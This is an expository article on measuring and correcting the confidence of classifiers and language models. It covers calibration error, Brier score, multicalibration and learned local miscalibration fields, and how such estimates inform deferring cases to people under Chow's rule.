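# Using local confidence estimates to decide when to defer or validate further, and the risk of false reliability

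## Confidence, calibration and the decision to rely on a model

A classifier is a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. It might label card payments as fraudulent or genuine, or pick one of four options in an exam question. Many classifiers also estimate the probability that each answer is correct. This estimate is the model's confidence, written $f(x)$ for an input $x$. People rarely have time to check every answer, so they can use the confidence to choose which ones to check. A bank could use the model's answer for payments where confidence is high and send the rest to an investigator.

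Using a model's confidence to decide when to rely on it works well only if that confidence is accurate, and it can be right on average but badly wrong for particular kinds of input. A local confidence estimate is meant to address this by estimating how often the model is right on inputs similar to the current one. Such estimates could help people choose which cases to take over and which to check further, but they could also make a score look more dependable than the evidence allows.

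It isn't obvious how to measure the confidence of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish between the probabilities a model computes for each piece of text, the confidence it writes out on request ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. Either the computed probabilities or the written ones can be good while the other is poor, so a confidence figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind it is.

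### Measuring calibration

Let $y$ be 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The residual is the outcome minus the confidence:

$$r = y - f(x)$$

At a confidence of 0.80, the residual is +0.20 for a correct answer and −0.80 for a wrong one. A single residual carries little information about calibration, because even a well-calibrated model would produce one of these two values. A negative average over many answers means the model is overconfident, and a positive average means it is underconfident.

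A model is calibrated if its confidence agrees with the share of answers that prove correct, at every level of confidence $p$:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p$$

If a model is calibrated, about 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) uses this example. Calibration is a property of a whole population of answers. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out, a model that always outputs 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

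Researchers cannot check the equation at each exact value of $p$ with finitely many cases, so they group answers into bins of similar confidence. A reliability diagram plots each bin's share of correct answers against its average confidence. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal, overconfident bins fall below it and underconfident bins lie above it.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, supply a recent case where the bins are nowhere near the diagonal. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated at 50% or better to resolve, with a probability for each, and then had it attack them all. An audit removed 13 entries that someone had already solved or whose wording was faulty. The other 87 came out like this:

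| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses such a table into one number. With $n$ answers in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

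where acc is the share of correct answers in a bin and conf is its average confidence. In plain terms, ECE is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, with large bins counting for more. For the 87 conjectures it is 0.513, and the lowest band alone contributes $\frac{42}{87} \times 0.477 \approx 0.23$ of that.

ECE has two known weaknesses. Its value shifts with the choice of bins, and a useless score can do very well on it: give every answer the model's overall accuracy as its confidence, and ECE drops to roughly zero. The Brier score avoids the bins altogether. It is the average squared residual,

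$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

so it measures how far the confidences lie from what happened, and large misses weigh heavily. Zero is perfect. In expectation only the true probabilities minimise it, which removes any advantage from bluffing or from hiding behind the average. Khaitan and colleagues report 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 one would get by putting 0.5 on every problem. (Some papers add up the squared errors over all the answer options, which makes the score run from 0 to 2. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) does this, and its figures don't compare with the ones here.)

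A poorly calibrated score can still be of some use for ranking problems. In the same experiment, the stated probabilities were very inaccurate, but a solved problem had a higher one than an unsolved problem about 71% of the time. I would treat that figure cautiously because it is based on nine solved problems, some of which shared a proof strategy.

A model's confidence can be too low as well as too high. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) tested whether models could name the author of a text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 27.0% of the time at an average confidence of 17.5%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right 5% of the time at an average confidence of 43%.

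Developers rarely give buyers calibration figures for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, and none reported calibration.

### Correcting the score

Recalibration uses cases with known outcomes to turn the model's score into a better one. Temperature scaling does this with a single number. Inside the model, each confidence starts as a raw score $z$, which a fixed function $\sigma$ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. Temperature scaling divides the raw score by a constant $T$ first. With two possible answers,

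$$f_{\text{new}}(x) = \sigma(z/T), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls confidences towards 0.5, and a $T$ below 1 pushes them towards the extremes. The engineer picks the $T$ that makes the known outcomes most probable. The ranking of the options stays the same, so the model's answers don't change.

Isotonic regression is more flexible. It maps old scores to new ones using the non-decreasing step function that minimises squared error on the known outcomes.

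Both methods can work well on average. For one image classifier with 100 categories, Guo and colleagues cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% with temperature scaling and to 4.99% with isotonic regression. But both compute the new score from the old score alone, except that with more than two options, temperature scaling also uses how the model spread the remaining probability. Neither uses any information about what kind of case it is.

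*RegioZH* (2026), a test of how well language models understand regional varieties of Chinese, shows that using one temperature for every group can leave some poorly calibrated. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 2.0 lowered expected calibration error (ECE) in every region and left accuracy unchanged, but Singapore's ECE only fell from 0.66 to 0.42. A separate temperature for Singapore might do better, but someone would first have to know that Singapore needs one.

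### What to do with an answer

A person or organisation that receives a model's answer can accept it, defer the case, or seek more evidence. Deferral means withholding the model's answer and leaving the case to a person, as when a diagnostic system passes a patient to a doctor because its confidence is low. Seeking more evidence, or additional validation, can mean ordering a second scan for one case, or collecting new labels or running an audit for a whole kind of case. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds options specific to software, such as passing a hard question to a stronger model or spending more computation on it.

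A confidence of 0.6 doesn't show why a model is uncertain, and the reason matters when deciding whether to defer or validate further. More training data may help if the model lacks knowledge, but it won't resolve the uncertainty if the input itself is ambiguous.

A good confidence score does not produce good decisions by itself. Someone also has to supply a rule for acting on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports an experiment in which the penalty for wrong answers increased. The models' written confidence stayed as informative as before, but the models failed to abstain when abstaining would have been the better choice.

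How careful that rule should be depends on the stakes. A use is high-stakes when errors do serious harm, are hard to reverse, and fall on people other than those who chose to rely on the model. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (Basu, 2026) contrasts a voice assistant that gives the wrong weather, which is a nuisance, with a mistake in a bank transfer, which can do real harm. Criminal sentencing meets all three conditions. If a tool overstates the chance that a defendant will reoffend, the defendant, rather than the judge or the vendor, bears the harm of a longer sentence.

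One word causes needless trouble in this literature. "Coverage" has three meanings:

- In work on selective prediction, where a model answers only above some confidence threshold $\tau$, coverage is the share of cases it answers, $P(f(X) \ge \tau)$.
- In conformal prediction, a technique that outputs a set of candidate answers $C(X)$ instead of a single one, coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer. The usual aim, in the notation of *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), is $P(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1 - \alpha$ for a chosen error level $\alpha$.
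- In work on datasets, coverage is the number of records that match some combination of attributes, such as sex, race and age. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, cite a rule of thumb of around 30 records per combination.

Coverage means different things in conformal prediction and selective prediction, and the two meanings are easily confused. Basu compared the methods on a set of requests to digital assistants, at an error level of 10%. Conformal prediction reached 90.4% coverage, meaning that the candidate set included the true category for that share of requests, with an average of 1.67 candidates per set. Selective prediction reached 94.0% coverage, which is the share of requests the system handled without help. The higher figure therefore doesn't make selective prediction the better method.

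"Acceptance rate" is a clearer name than "coverage" for the share of cases a model decides itself. "Coverage" can then mean labelled coverage, the part of the input space with enough cases whose outcomes are known to support a local estimate. This definition is stricter than the one used by Asudeh and colleagues, who count records whether or not their outcomes are known.

### Right on average, wrong by type

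Suppose a model assigns a confidence of 0.80 to each of 1,000 cases. Half are type A and half are type B, and the model is much more accurate on type A.

| | Cases | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Average residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% | +0.15 |
| Type B | 500 | 325 | 175 | 65% | −0.15 |
| Together | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 80% | 0 |

Overall accuracy is 80%, matching the confidence. The reliability diagram has a single point, on the diagonal, and ECE is zero. Temperature scaling would give $T = 1$ and isotonic regression would map 0.80 to 0.80, so neither would change anything. Yet 175 of the 200 errors are in type B. Someone who accepts a type B answer expecting a one in five chance of error actually faces a chance of more than one in three.

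A confidence threshold is no help here either. Any threshold up to 0.80 accepts all 1,000 cases and any higher one defers them all.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.16 if the model gives every case a confidence of 0.80, and would be 0.1375 if it gave type A cases 0.95 and type B cases 0.65. But 0.16 is also the score one would expect from 1,000 cases that each really had an 80% chance of being right, so one has to look at the cases themselves to tell the two situations apart.

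Real models do show errors of opposite sign on different kinds of question. In ConfidenceBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and about recalling exact words from books, but slightly underconfident about questions whose answers it had no way of knowing. Its overall Brier score was also very poor, which was reason enough for suspicion without a breakdown by category, and ConfidenceBench had defined its categories in advance. The problem is harder when the overall score looks fine and no record marks which cases are type B.

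One might want to skip types altogether and ask how reliable each individual answer is. That is in general impossible to measure, as Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2022), in *Local calibration*, note; what one can measure is the average over a set of similar predictions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (May 2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, take this route without any list of types to start from, by averaging residuals over inputs that a trained network places close together. Their target is the miscalibration field, the expected residual at each input:

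$$\delta(x) = E[\,Y - f(X) \mid X = x\,]$$

In the example above it is +0.15 throughout type A and −0.15 throughout type B.

In the broader impact statement in their appendix, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write that diagnostics of this kind can support "decisions about when to defer or seek additional validation". They also warn that the regions these diagnostics find depend on the labelled data at hand, and that the method may miss failures on underrepresented groups or in actual use. Uncritical use of local correction "could create a false sense of reliability", especially where the stakes are high, so they want the method used alongside task-specific validation, fairness analysis and human oversight. Their experiments measure calibration error before and after correction, but don't test whether anyone defers the right cases as a result, or whether a corrected score misleads the people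 who see it.

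## Estimating and correcting confidence for similar inputs

The miscalibration field can also be written as

$$\delta(x) = \eta(x) - f(x)$$

where $\eta(x)$ is the true probability that the model's answer to $x$ is correct. Nobody can observe $\eta(x)$, so any estimate of the field has to pool the outcomes of several cases, and the result depends on which cases go into the pool.

### Related measures of calibration error

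A reliability diagram pools all cases with the same confidence. It estimates $E[Y - f(X) \mid f(X) = p]$, the average of the field over all inputs with confidence $p$. Across types A and B in the earlier example, this average is zero.

If somebody can name the groups that matter, they can demand calibration inside each one. Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced this requirement, multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). The groups may overlap, so one question can count as both "medicine" and "arithmetic". Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, measure the error on a group $g$ as

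$$K(f, g) = \sum_{v} P(f(X) = v \mid X \in g)\,\bigl(v - E[\,Y \mid f(X) = v,\; X \in g\,]\bigr)^2$$

and count a model as multicalibrated if $K(f,g) \le \alpha / P(X \in g)$ for every group on the list, where $\alpha$ is a chosen tolerance. Dividing by the group's share of all cases gives small groups a looser limit.

The usual algorithm patches the scores one piece at a time:

1. For each group $g$ and each score $v$, find $u$, the share of correct answers among the cases in $g$ with score $v$.
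2. Choose the pair with the largest value of $P(f(X) = v,\; X \in g)\,(v - u)^2$.
3. Change the score of those cases from $v$ to $u$ and leave all other scores alone.
4. Repeat until every group is within its limit.

Each patch lowers the expected Brier score by exactly the value computed in step 2. If the list contains types A and B, each patch lowers the score by $0.5 \times 0.15^2 = 0.01125$, and the two together lower it from 0.16 to 0.1375. The list can be long, because in the 2017 analysis the number of labelled cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, although the running time grows in proportion to the number of groups.

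But a list of groups can leave out the ones that matter. Fedorova and colleagues built a predictor of whether answers by Qwen3-8B, an open language model, were correct, and multicalibrated it by topic. Among computer-security answers with scores between 70% and 80%, the predictor looked well calibrated, with an average confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But when they split these answers by the model's written reasoning, accuracy was 50.0% where the reasoning contained several plausible answers and 90.6% for the rest. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups, which is the problem of types A and B in real data. Adding groups based on the reasoning cut the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four benchmarks, compared with topic groups alone.

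Local calibration error needs no list. Luo and colleagues pool cases that resemble $x$ and also fall into the same confidence bin, which they write as $\beta(x)$:

$$\mathrm{LCE}(x) = \left|\frac{\sum_{i \in \beta(x)} \bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)\,k(x, x_i)}{\sum_{i \in \beta(x)} k(x, x_i)}\right|$$

The kernel $k$ gives similar inputs a large weight and dissimilar ones a weight near zero. A bandwidth controls how quickly the weight falls off. With a very wide bandwidth all cases in the bin count equally, and with a very narrow one only the nearest case counts. Unlike the miscalibration field, LCE drops the sign, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. It measures similarity using features from an existing image network or from inside the classifier itself, and these features aren't tuned to reveal calibration errors.

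Luo and colleagues applied it to a classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. In the best-calibrated confidence bin, the overall calibration error was 0.0061, but the average local error was 0.0411. They conclude that the images on which the model is overconfident and those on which it is underconfident form separate clusters within the bin. Some of that difference would appear even for a perfectly calibrated model, because the local errors are averaged as absolute values and chance fluctuations can't cancel out. Their correction, LoRe, replaces a confidence with the weighted share of correct answers among similar cases in the same bin.

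Grouping loss measures how much a calibrated score hides, as a single number for the whole model. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration*, start from a known way of splitting the expected Brier score into three parts. With $C = E[Y \mid f(X)]$, the accuracy at a given score,

$$E[(f - Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(f - C)^2]}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{E[(C - \eta)^2]}_{\text{grouping}} + \underbrace{E[\eta(1 - \eta)]}_{\text{irreducible}}$$

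For types A and B, $C$ is 0.80 and $\eta$ is either 0.95 or 0.65, so the grouping loss is $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ and the whole sum is $0.16 = 0 + 0.0225 + 0.1375$. (Perez-Lebel and colleagues add the squared errors for both "right" and "wrong", which would double the grouping loss to 0.045.) Grouping loss is the variance of the miscalibration field among inputs with the same score, so it measures how large the problem is but doesn't identify which inputs are affected.

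The true grouping loss depends on the unknown $\eta$, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They use half the data to divide cases with similar scores into regions, measure how much accuracy varies between regions on the other half, and subtract the variation expected from chance. They found little or no grouping loss on data resembling the models' training data, but they found a substantial amount on unfamiliar images and topics, and isotonic regression didn't remove it.

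### Averaging residuals over similar cases

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar estimate the field itself, sign included, from labelled cases that each have an input $x_i$ and a residual $r_i$. A function $\phi$ turns every input into a point in space. The estimate at a new input is a weighted average of the residuals around it:

$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K_\sigma(x, x_i)\, r_i}{\sum_i K_\sigma(x, x_i)}, \qquad K_\sigma(x, x_i) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

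A labelled case at the same point as $x$ gets a weight of 1. The weight falls to 0.37 at a distance of $\sigma$ and to 0.02 at $2\sigma$. The denominator is the neighbourhood mass $m(x)$, which measures how much labelled evidence lies near $x$.

Suppose a new question has a confidence of 0.80, and only three labelled questions lie near it, with weights of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. The model gave each of those a confidence of 0.80 as well, but got only the second one right. The estimate is

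$$\hat\delta = \frac{0.9(-0.8) + 0.6(0.2) + 0.5(-0.8)}{0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5} = \frac{-1.00}{2.0} = -0.50$$

Taken at face value, this means the model is right only 30% of the time on such questions. A mass of 2 is far too little evidence to conclude that, but $\hat\delta$ alone doesn't show how little evidence there is.

### Learning which inputs are similar

The difficult part is choosing $\phi$. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tried the language model's own hidden state, the long list of numbers it computes while processing the question, and the estimates mostly showed the same mild overconfidence everywhere. Questions on the same subject have similar hidden states, but the model can be overconfident on some of them and underconfident on others.

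They therefore train a small neural network to rearrange the hidden states, so that cases with similar calibration errors end up near each other. The network tries to make the average squared estimate as large as possible:

$$\hat J(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat\delta(x_i)^2$$

In the earlier example, if $\phi$ mixes types A and B together, their residuals cancel and $\hat J$ is about 0. If $\phi$ separates them, the estimates are +0.15 and −0.15 and $\hat J$ is 0.0225, which equals the grouping loss.

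However, the network can raise $\hat J$ even further by memorising noise. If it places every labelled case far from all the others, each case's only neighbour is itself, and $\hat\delta(x_i)$ is just that case's residual. Then $\hat J$ is the average squared residual, which is the Brier score of 0.16, seven times the value for the correct answer.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add a penalty for low neighbourhood mass to prevent this. The network minimises

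$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat\delta(x_i)^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[\max(0,\; m_{\min} - m_i)\bigr]^2$$

where $m_i$ is the mass around case $i$, $m_{\min}$ is a target of 20, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A case with a mass above the target costs nothing.

To choose $\lambda$ and the bandwidth $\sigma$, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar add $\hat\delta(x)$ to the confidence on a separate validation set and keep the settings with the lowest Brier score. The loss can't be used for this choice because its value changes with both settings whether or not the estimates improve. Validation also detects a map that has memorised noise, since memorised residuals don't help on new cases.

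### The variance bound

Averaging makes the estimate less noisy, and the neighbourhood mass limits how noisy it can be. Write the estimate as $\sum_i w_i r_i$, where $w_i = K_\sigma(x, x_i)/m(x)$. A single residual has variance $\eta(1-\eta)$, which is at most $\tfrac14$. No kernel weight exceeds 1, so the squared kernel weights add up to at most $m(x)$. If $\phi$ is fixed in advance,

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\hat\delta(x)\bigr) \le \frac14 \sum_i w_i^2 \le \frac{1}{4\,m(x)}$$

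The standard deviation could be as high as 0.35 with a mass of 2, as in the three-question example, but it is at most 0.11 with a mass of 20 and 0.025 with a mass of 400. The target of 20 applies within training batches of 1,024 cases. The final estimates use up to 20,000 labelled cases, so an input that resembles the training data should usually have a mass much greater than 20.

The bound limits only noise. If $\phi$ mixes types A and B in equal numbers, a mass of 10,000 gives an estimate of zero with a standard deviation of at most 0.005, but that estimate is wrong by 0.15 for every case.

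The assumption that $\phi$ is fixed is also a problem, because in practice the network learns $\phi$ from the same residuals that it later averages. It may have mapped cases that went wrong by chance close together, and a new case that lands among them would get a falsely negative estimate however large the mass. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar say that the bound doesn't guarantee recovery of the true field, and that nobody yet knows when the learned map can be trusted to recover it.

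### Turning the estimate into a new score

Adding $\hat\delta(x)$ to the confidence can give impossible results. A confidence of 0.95 with an estimate of +0.10 would become 1.05. The local correction avoids this by moving the score a fraction of the way towards 0 or 1:

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) - f(x)\,\tanh\bigl(\alpha\,|\hat\delta(x)|\bigr) & \text{if } \hat\delta(x) < 0 \\[4pt] f(x) + \bigl(1 - f(x)\bigr)\tanh\bigl(\alpha\,|\hat\delta(x)|\bigr) & \text{if } \hat\delta(x) \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

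The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, so the new score stays between 0 and 1. Here $\alpha$ is a scale factor chosen using the validation set, not the tolerance in multicalibration.

This has a drawback even when the estimates are perfect. For types A and B, both estimates have a size of 0.15, so both scores move by the same fraction of the available room, but a score of 0.80 has much more room below it than above. The Brier score is lowest when $\alpha$ is about 1.5, which gives type B a confidence of 0.62 (its accuracy is 0.65) but leaves type A clearly underconfident at 0.84 (its accuracy is 0.95). The Brier score falls from 0.16 to 0.143, whereas adding the estimates directly to the scores would have lowered it to 0.1375.

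### Experiments with known and unknown errors

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the true field. They placed 10,000 points in three clusters and made the model overconfident in one, underconfident in another and accurate in the third. The overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. On held-out points, the estimated field had a correlation of 0.95 with the true one, although the method never saw the cluster labels.

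The method also recovered fields that rise and fall like waves well, unless the errors were both small and quickly changing. A network trained to predict each residual directly did much worse, even though it was larger and trained for longer. Its correlation with the true field was close to zero for the fastest waves.

In the wave experiments, choosing the settings $\sigma$ and $\lambda$ by the corrected Brier score usually came close to the best available choice, with a median loss in correlation of 0.008. For the weakest waves, however, the loss was 0.41 at one frequency and 0.56 at another. When miscalibration is slight, the procedure may select settings that largely miss it.

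The main study used 12 base language models, which have not had the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They came from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Three of the four datasets consist of multiple-choice exam questions. MedMCQA covers medicine, and MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro cover many subjects. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its chosen option.

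The fourth dataset, HH-RLHF, contains pairs of chatbot replies and a record of which one a person preferred. Here $f(x)$ is the probability that the first reply is the preferred one, whichever reply the model favours. A negative field therefore means that the model gave the first reply too high a probability, which isn't always overconfidence in the usual sense. If the model gives the first reply a 10% chance and the true figure is 5%, the field is negative, but the model was slightly underconfident in its choice of the second reply.

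For each of the 48 model-dataset pairs, the method identified an overconfident region, where $\hat\delta(x) < -0.05$, and an underconfident region, where $\hat\delta(x) > 0.05$. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then measured calibration error on held-out cases, using a version of ECE that replaces bins with smooth averaging. The "gap" is the calibration error in the worse of the two regions minus the calibration error on the whole test set.

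The gap was at least 0.06 in 18 of the 48 pairs. It was smaller in the other 30, and close to zero in several of them. So hidden miscalibration is common in these models but far from universal. In several model families, the estimated field varied more in the larger models.

According to the main text, the worst region in those 18 pairs held 41% of test cases on average. But the paper's list of region sizes for individual pairs gives an average of about 26% for the same 18, with a range of 0.7% to 48.3%. A separate table reports a median of 49.8%, which is higher than any of the 18 listed sizes. The regions are often large, but the 41% average is unreliable.

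Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared local correction with isotonic regression and temperature scaling. Both older methods reduced calibration error over all test cases, but they did so unevenly across regions and often made calibration worse where it had been good. Local correction reduced the error in both overconfident and underconfident regions without worsening calibration elsewhere. Its advantage over isotonic regression was greatest where the estimated field varied most.

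This comparison favours local correction because the same estimated field both defines the regions and supplies the correction. The test cases were new, so the improvement is not just memorisation, but it would be more convincing on independently chosen groups, such as exam subjects. The language-model experiments also leave out multicalibration and LoRe, so they don't show whether learning a new map works better than those older ways of using the input.

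### How much of the gap is real

A method that searches for badly calibrated regions will tend to find some, even in noise. To check for this, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar shuffled the outcomes in the training and validation data, but not the test data, and reran the whole procedure 20 times for each of six pairs. They also repeated the normal procedure with different random seeds to see whether it would produce the same field.

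| Dataset | Model | Gap, real outcomes | Gap, shuffled outcomes | Same sign across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Ministral-3-14B | 0.117 | 0.000 | 79% |
| HH-RLHF | Ministral-3-3B | 0.049 | 0.000 | 86% |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.083 | 0.040 | 86% |
| HH-RLHF | Qwen3-8B | 0.135 | 0.063 | 83% |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.124 | 0.025 | 91% |
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.084 | 0.000 | 82% |

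The real gap is larger than the shuffled gap in every row, which is good evidence that the method finds something. For three pairs, the shuffled gap is practically zero. But for Qwen3-8B on HH-RLHF it is 0.063, nearly half the real gap of 0.135 and above the 0.06 threshold that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use to pick out substantial cases. That result is hard to reconcile with their statement that the shuffled fields "do not identify meaningful regions with high calibration error".

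The natural explanation is that the search itself produces part of the gap, but the shuffling test could also produce it. Shuffling gives each case the outcome of some other case, so its expected outcome is the overall average $\bar y$. Its expected residual is then $\bar y - f(x)$, which is negative for high scores and positive for low ones. The network can learn this pattern, and the regions it finds are then little more than high-scoring and low-scoring cases. If the model's real calibration is worse at one end of the scale, a gap appears.

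On either explanation, a gap of 0.063 is not evidence of regions that a reliability diagram would miss. A cleaner test would shuffle outcomes only among cases with similar scores. That would preserve the relationship between score and outcome while breaking any link between the outcome and everything else about the input.

Shuffled results exist for only six pairs, all chosen because they had already shown moderate or high variation. At least 12 of the 18 pairs with large gaps have no such comparison. The paper gives confidence intervals for all the gaps, but they treat the regions as fixed, so they leave out any error from the search.

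Fields from runs with different seeds had correlations between 0.81 and 0.98, which is encouraging for a map of general trends. The results are less reassuring for a decision about a single case, because two runs disagreed about the sign for 9% to 21% of test cases, depending on the pair. Many of those cases probably have estimates near zero, where the sign matters little, but the paper doesn't break them down.

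The choice of data and models also limits the findings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar split every dataset at random, so the test cases came from the same source as the labelled ones, and the results don't show how the correction behaves after conditions change. They chose base models for their wider range of confidences, but most people use models with further training, which often makes calibration worse. The models are also small by current standards. Larger assistants may well have hidden regions, but these experiments can't show how big those regions are or how well the method would find them.

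### Other corrections that use the input

Several research groups have corrected confidence separately for different kinds of input, most with simpler methods. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked language models about people, companies and songs. They used a decision tree to sort the questions into eight groups by the model's internal representation of each question, then fitted a separate isotonic regression to each group.

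This gave a lower Brier score than a single isotonic regression in all 17 of the paper's main comparisons, but the gain varied widely. For Mistral-7B on questions about who composed a song, the score fell by 22% with one way of obtaining confidence and by 6% with another. With the second way, it fell by just 0.4% on birth dates. The method had no advantage on open-ended questions.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, took a similar approach with 14 models on three software tasks: repairing bugs, repairing security flaws, and revising code in response to a reviewer's comments. They grouped similar cases and fitted a separate Platt scaling to each group. Platt scaling is temperature scaling with an added constant, so it can shift scores as well as stretch them. The separate fits beat a single fit mainly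 on revisions in response to reviewers' comments, with smaller gains on the two kinds of repair.

Their results also show that an informative starting score matters even with correction by group. Most of the text in a code revision is trivial to predict, but a single wrong piece can break the program. The probability of the least likely piece was a better basis for confidence than an average over the whole text.

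In *Multiclass Local Calibration with the Jensen-Shannon Distance*, Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2025) also learn a new map of the inputs for image classifiers. They train a small network so that its probabilities match the frequency of each category among nearby images. The finished model is fast because it needs the labelled neighbours only during training, but for the same reason its score comes without a neighbourhood mass.

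The local method had the lowest average local error on all three datasets. Dirichlet calibration, which uses only the class probabilities, did best overall on ordinary expected calibration error (ECE). On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, its ECE was 0.0037, compared with 0.0048 for the local method. A buyer who compared only ECE could therefore pick the model with worse local calibration.

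The largest local error was still about 0.7 on two of the three datasets after the local method was applied. The model may have been badly wrong somewhere, or the estimate at that point may have rested on very few images. Barbera and colleagues describe the trade-off behind this, in which a narrow bandwidth leaves too few cases to average and a wide one mixes in cases that aren't really similar.

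The studies use different models, tasks and measures, so the methods can't be ranked by their percentages. They all show that using information about the input can improve a confidence score beyond what isotonic regression or Platt scaling achieves alone. They also show that the benefit depends heavily on the task, so a team would have to measure it on its own data before relying on it.

Correcting confidence separately for each kind of input also helps with deferral because it can change the order of the cases. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives an example of a correction that keeps the order the same. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the best temperature for one severely overconfident model was about 48, which squeezed confidences between 0.5 and 1.0 into the range from 0.50 to 0.62. The new scores were better calibrated, but the cases stayed in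 the same order, so accepting the most confident half would have selected exactly the same answers as before.

Local correction can give different confidences to cases that previously had the same score. Once types A and B have confidences of 0.84 and 0.62, a threshold of 0.7 accepts type A and defers type B. Unlike Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, Luo and colleagues tested such a decision, in an ImageNet simulation where the classifier could answer "unsure" for a small penalty or risk a larger one for a wrong label. LoRe did better than the score-only methods over a wide range of penalties. The penalty for "unsure" was the same for every image, regardless of how hard it would have been for a person to label.

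## When to defer a case to a person

An "unsure" answer is only useful if somebody then handles the case. In deferral, a person handles it without seeing the model's answer. This differs from a refusal, where a chatbot turns down a request and nobody takes it over. It also differs from showing a low confidence score beside an answer, because the person sees that answer and may lean towards it.

Passing the case to a stronger model doesn't count as deferral here either. The stronger model usually costs less than a person's time, but it may fail on the same inputs. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) cites earlier work in which such chains of models gained little from relying on the same confidence signal.

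### Chow's rule

The standard rule for deferral comes from C. K. Chow, who studied when a character-recognition system should reject an input, in papers of 1957 and 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong accepted answer costs 1, and a deferral costs $c$. The figure $c$ covers the person's time, the delay and the person's own mistakes. If the model's answer to $x$ is right with probability $\eta(x)$, accepting it has an expected cost of $1 - \eta(x)$. Accepting is therefore the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

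$$1 - \eta(x) \le c, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad \eta(x) \ge 1 - c.$$

Only the ratio of the two costs matters. If a deferral costs \$20 and an error costs \$1,000, then $c$ is 0.02, and the model should keep only the cases it is at least 98% likely to get right.

For types A and B from the earlier example, let $c$ be 0.25, so the threshold is 0.75. Accuracy is 95% for type A and 65% for type B.

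| Policy | Calculation | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Defer everything | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Defer only type B | 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.25 | 0.15 |

The uncorrected confidence is 0.80 for every case, so a threshold of 0.75 accepts them all, with a loss of 0.20. A local estimate that separates the two types of case would reduce that loss by a quarter.

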